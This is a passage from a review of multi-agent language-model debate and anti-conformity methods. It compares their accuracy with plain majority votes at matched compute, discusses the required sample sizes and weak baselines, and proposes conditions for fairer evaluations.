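These methods suit groups of different models that answer separately. They don't help with copies of one model given the same instructions, because the copies would all get the same weight. After a discussion, agents may also agree because they read one another's messages, which would distort the accuracy estimates.

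### Refusing to stop on fragile agreement

A rule can also keep the group from deciding too early. *ECMR* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses what a group does next. It can ask for a proposal, a challenge, a check, an arbitration between answers or a more varied argument. It can also correct an agent that has strayed from its role, or stop the discussion. It is not allowed to stop if the group's agreement seems to rest on repetition of the same evidence.

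The controller begins with a simple measure of that danger:

r = g(1 − H)(1 − I).

Here g is the leading answer's share of the group's support, H measures how evenly that support is spread over separate lines of argument, and I measures how much the pieces of evidence differ after duplicates are removed. All three run from 0 to 1. If the leading answer has 90% of the support, r is 0.50 when H is 0.2 and I is 0.3, but only 0.05 when H is 0.8 and I is 0.7. Three agents that answer 18 with the same faulty sum would resemble the first, high-risk case.

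A trained component uses this and other information to estimate the probability that the group is confident in a wrong or unsupported answer. If the estimate is 0.20 or more, the controller cannot stop and must choose another step, for up to six rounds. The group then returns whichever answer leads. The extra steps give a minority more time, but its answer wins only if they move support to it. The measure I also relies on differences in meaning, which Tieman and Markou found to be a poor guide to whether models make independent errors.

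On 9,000 medical, legal and financial questions, reported accuracy rose from 62.1% with a single call to the model to 84.9% with the controller, and the reported rate of confident but wrong or unsupported conclusions fell from 40.7% to 17.0%. Outsiders can't check these figures, because the release does not include the full set of individual answers, and Liu and colleagues adjusted some averages by difficulty level to match the overall result.

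The smaller sets that were released are much less favorable. On 150 questions, accuracy was 74.7% with a single call and 76.0% with the controller's risk check, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). On 50 medical questions listed individually, the full system made nine correct answers wrong and corrected two, so it got 37 right, compared with 44 for the single call. This evidence does not establish that the controller makes groups more accurate, though the idea of checking the basis for agreement before stopping is sound.

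### Keeping the minority on record

When no rule can reliably identify a correct minority, a group can still report the disagreement. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a procedure called Deliberative Collective Intelligence. Four agents with different roles define the problem, explore options, challenge them and combine the results. They write their proposals separately, criticize and revise them, and score the finalists. If no option has enough support after two rounds, a fixed series of tie-breaking rules selects one.

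Every session ends with what Prakash calls a decision packet, which contains the selected option, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next steps and the conditions for reopening the decision. In the cube example, the packet might select 18 and record that two agents answered 31 because the others had left out a pair of faces. A suitable condition would be to reopen the decision if the sums do not multiply to 1001. The sums 7 and 11, which give the answer 18, multiply to 77.

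Prakash tested the procedure on 45 tasks, most of them open-ended, such as software design and policy analysis. All the agents were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The scores therefore measure how good an answer seemed to that model, not whether it was correct.

| Method | All 45 tasks | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
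| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Choice among four separate answers | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Deliberative Collective Intelligence | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |

The procedure scored lower overall than a single agent and used about 62 times as many tokens. It did best on the hidden-profile tasks, where it beat the single agent by 0.31 points, but there were only five of these. It scored lowest on routine tasks, and Prakash observed agents inventing tensions in straightforward problems. Removing the special roles, the required message types or the closing procedure did not lower the average score, so the experiment does not show that any of these parts helped.

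The procedure produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, and the other methods never did. This shows that the procedure follows its own format, but an answer can also warn readers without a minority report. The single agent's answers listed more objections on average (7.3 compared with 3.8) and more risks (10.5 compared with 4.3). Prakash did not test whether the minority reports contained better answers than the ones selected, or whether people who read them reopened the right decisions.

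## Do these mechanisms beat a plain vote at the same cost?

A discussion among models takes more computation than a single answer. A designer could instead use that computation for self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question many times and taking a majority vote over its answers. An anti-conformity mechanism is worth the extra computation only if it does better than this vote, but many studies compare it with a weaker baseline.

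### What counts as the same cost

Suppose three agents answer a question separately and then discuss it for two rounds. The question is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), and each response is 300. The agents write nine responses, three from each agent, for a total of 2,700 tokens. Nine separate answers would take the same number.

Debate uses more tokens than a plain vote with the same number of answers because its agents read more. In each discussion round, every agent reads the question and all three earlier responses, so the group reads 6,300 tokens, compared with 900 for nine separate answers. Both methods also write 2,700 tokens, which brings the totals to 9,000 for the debate and 3,600 for the vote. With 9,000 tokens, the vote could use 22 answers instead of nine. A study that matches only the number of answers therefore gives debate more computation.

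### Debate against repeated sampling

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They allowed about six calls to the model per question. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

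Repeated sampling was even harder to beat. Zhang and colleagues report GPT-4o-mini's self-consistency scores on seven of the question sets. Across five debate methods, debate scored higher than self-consistency in three of 35 comparisons. On these sets, self-consistency averaged 80.4%, a single step-by-step answer 79.0%, and Du and colleagues' debate procedure 77.7%.

The choice of baseline helps explain why earlier studies were more favorable to debate. Debate with GPT-4o-mini usually beat a single agent that was given only the question and not asked to reason step by step. On MMLU, that agent scored 65.3%, the debate procedure of Du and colleagues 74.7%, and a single step-by-step answer 80.7%. A study without the step-by-step baseline would have shown a nine-point gain from debate.

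Debate can also be less accurate than a vote that uses fewer responses. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, which requires a third as many responses. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each group on three sets of questions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

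Accuracy fell most in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, from 40% to 28% on MMLU. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a point on every set. In many groups, accuracy kept falling from one round to the next, and agents abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned.

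### Large gains on logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports the most favorable results. Agents read statements from the players in a puzzle and had to work out whether each player was a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Most teams had three agents, drawn from models such as GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Debate raised the share of puzzles that teams solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% for four-player puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% for eight-player puzzles.

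These gains are too large to dismiss as chance, but the discussion also used more computation than the initial proposals, which alone produced the 17.3%. The agents discussed one player at a time and then revised their answers for that player. On a four-player puzzle, each agent wrote an initial proposal, eight further messages and a final answer. Agents that worked through the players one by one without seeing each other's messages might also have improved a great deal.

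The starting vote was also unusually weak. The average agent solved 35.3% of the four-player puzzles before the debate, about twice as many as the vote did, probably because weaker agents outvoted a stronger one. Repeated answers from the strongest model would have been a tougher baseline.

The study gives better evidence about which agents can resist a wrong majority. When they began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini agents 30.0%, compared with 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team. When they began in a correct majority, all the models kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. The stronger models were therefore better at correcting errors without losing correct answers, though some of those corrections might have happened even without peers.

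### Replications in 2026

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of each model answered and then discussed for two rounds, giving nine responses in total. The paper compared this with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
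| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate gained four points over a single answer, and the vote gained slightly more. The difference between debate and the vote was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored higher. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, so a vote using the same number of tokens could have included about 30 answers.

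Discussion moved answers toward the truth in this study. Agents made helpful changes in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%, which is better than the head-counting model predicts. But this doesn't mean that a mechanism is worth the computation, because separate answers can raise accuracy just as much. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the agents first read one another's answers, and three more rounds added nothing.

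In the same experiment, giving three agents nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by between 4.2 and 7.3 points on the three harder sets, compared with debate without personas. Teams with very different personas recovered part of the loss on MMLU. A test of an "independent expert" persona therefore needs a neutral persona as a control. Without one, a drop in accuracy from role-playing could hide an effect on conformity.

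Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds. They added a condition in which agents reconsidered their answers without seeing anything from their peers. In another, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether extra text alone affected the answers. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult subjects from MMLU.

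| Questions and model | Debate | Reconsidering alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

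Groups whose agents reconsidered alone did better than debating groups in all six rows and used 30% to 45% as many tokens. In the first row, a single Qwen agent's first answer was right 25.6% of the time on GSM-Hard. Reconsidering alone added 35 points and debate added 33, so without this control the gain would appear to come from debate.

The results may depend on tight length limits. Agents could write at most 350 tokens per turn on GSM-Hard, and their peers saw only a shortened version of their reasoning. The margins of error are also too narrow. They are the size expected from 300 different questions, but in five of the six rows the answers seem to come from 100 questions that each group answered three times.

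### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Computation can also go into a single agent that reasons for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. Their strongest model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. *PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. With 100 thinking tokens, debate led by 7.7 points, but that budget was too small for either method to finish reasoning. Single agents led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens, and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000.

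*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reached the opposite result when it matched the number of tokens that agents wrote. Debate beat a single agent with a long chain of reasoning, but self-consistency did at least as well as debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a comparison of open-weight models, debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

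A limited search found no equal-cost comparison using the leading models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models partly because frontier models make few mistakes on common tests, which leaves too little for debate to correct. It is therefore still unclear whether stronger models gain more from discussion, and finding out would require harder questions.

### Does mixing models help?

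Zhang and colleagues proposed mixing models to improve debate's poor results. Each time an agent responds, it uses a model picked at random, and this improved all the debate methods they tried. But they measured the gain against the average result of the two models in the mixture. A plain vote over answers from both models can beat that average too, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from discussion.

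Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote, using 80 teams of three different models. The vote was over nine separate answers, three from each model in the team. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%. Debate scored 1.04 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower on a second sample of questions.

Mixing different models made discussion better at correcting errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Mixing also improved the vote over separate answers. In 19 cases, a weak or middling team beat its best member by at least ten points after a debate. The average gain in these cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with the vote.

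Larger teams narrowed the gap. With four models and five agents, debate and voting were about equally accurate overall. Debate was significantly better in only one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU when the weakest model appeared twice. This deserves another test, but with so many comparisons it could be due to chance. For now, a designer with several models has better evidence for pooling their separate answers than for having them debate.

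### A fairer test

These studies suggest five conditions for testing a mechanism against conformity:

1. The baseline should be a vote over separate answers with the same total number of tokens, using the same models in the same proportions.
2. A control group should reconsider as many times as the debating agents, without seeing any peers.
3. Researchers should count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately, for the agents and for the group's final answer.
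4. The questions should include correct and incorrect opening majorities, with separate results for each.
5. Researchers should remove each component in turn, such as the prompt, the filter or the decision rule.

The fourth condition makes it possible to estimate when a mechanism will beat a plain vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports the necessary figures for AgentAuditor, a system that examines the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor chose the right answer on 65.4% of questions where only a minority was right and 97.3% of questions where the majority was right. By definition, a plain vote scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

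AgentAuditor therefore beats the vote if there is more than about one correct minority for every 24 correct majorities (2.7/65.4). A language model that judged the same debates was right in 6.7% of those with a correct minority and 89.6% of those with a correct majority. It would beat the vote only if correct minorities were more than 1.5 times as common as correct majorities. These figures leave out the compute used by the audit, so they meet the fourth condition but not the first.

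A test also needs a context window, the maximum text a model can handle at once, large enough for the whole discussion. Ferreira and colleagues found that some agents returned empty answers after long transcripts filled the window, which made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting in one comparison. The difference almost disappeared after they enlarged the window.

### How many questions does it need?

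Two methods that answer the same questions will often both be right or both be wrong. Only the remaining questions distinguish them. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one method is right, and g the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of questions required is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · d / g².

The first number in the brackets sets the significance level and the second sets the chance of detection. If a mechanism turns 6% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, d is 0.10, g is 0.02, and n is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 questions. About 120 answers would change for the better and 80 for the worse.

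With 500 questions and the same d, a study could reliably detect a gain of about four points or more. With 100 questions, the gain would have to be about nine points, which would require nearly every change to be an improvement. Running the same 100 questions several times reduces the noise from varying answers but doesn't show how the mechanism would do on other questions. Many gains in this field are smaller than these limits.

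### What 39 right reversals and 9 wrong ones show

Minority Sentinel, the program that decides whether to overturn a two-to-one vote, corrected 39 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. If each of these 48 reversals had been equally likely to help or hurt, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.000015, by a paired test.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gain, even though only 48 answers changed. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.9 to 2.5 points. An ordinary test that ignored that both accuracy figures come from the same 1,754 questions would not have found a significant difference.

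The test is valid only if the researchers fixed the rule before they saw the results. He and colleagues instead tried 91 thresholds for each set of questions and kept the one with the largest gain. A threshold high enough to prevent all reversals gives a gain of zero, so this search is unlikely to end with a loss. The positive gains on all six sets are therefore weak evidence that the rule helps. The gain was also positive in 20 repetitions with different random seeds, but these reused the same questions.

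Even a valid p-value would be weak evidence about how the program performs on new tasks. The program was trained and tested on the same six sets and three models, and the signs of a correct minority may differ elsewhere. A better test would train the program and choose its threshold on five sets, then apply both unchanged to the sixth.

### Which published gains meet these conditions?

None of the gains described so far meets all five criteria. Minority Sentinel counts changes in both directions, but its baseline is a vote taken after the debate. The debate takes nine responses, and GPT-4o then reads the transcript. A plain vote over nine separate answers, three from each model, would be a fairer baseline and might already recover some of the correct minority answers.

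Liu and colleagues' self-debate training has some of the strongest evidence, but they compared a vote on five first answers with a vote after debate that used ten responses. A vote over at least ten separate answers from the trained model would be a fairer baseline for measuring the gain from debate.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared debate with a stronger baseline, a vote over 20 separate answers. Debate's advantage came mostly from one small set of questions and needs replication on a larger one. Cui and colleagues tested the parts of FREE-MAD separately but did not compare them with a vote on the agents' first answers.

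The argument for voting does not hold for hidden profiles, where every agent has misleading evidence, because more sampling cannot replace an exchange of facts. If a program can collect all the facts, the right baseline is a single agent that has them. Discussion has the clearest advantage over a vote when agents hold different facts and nobody can pool them in advance.
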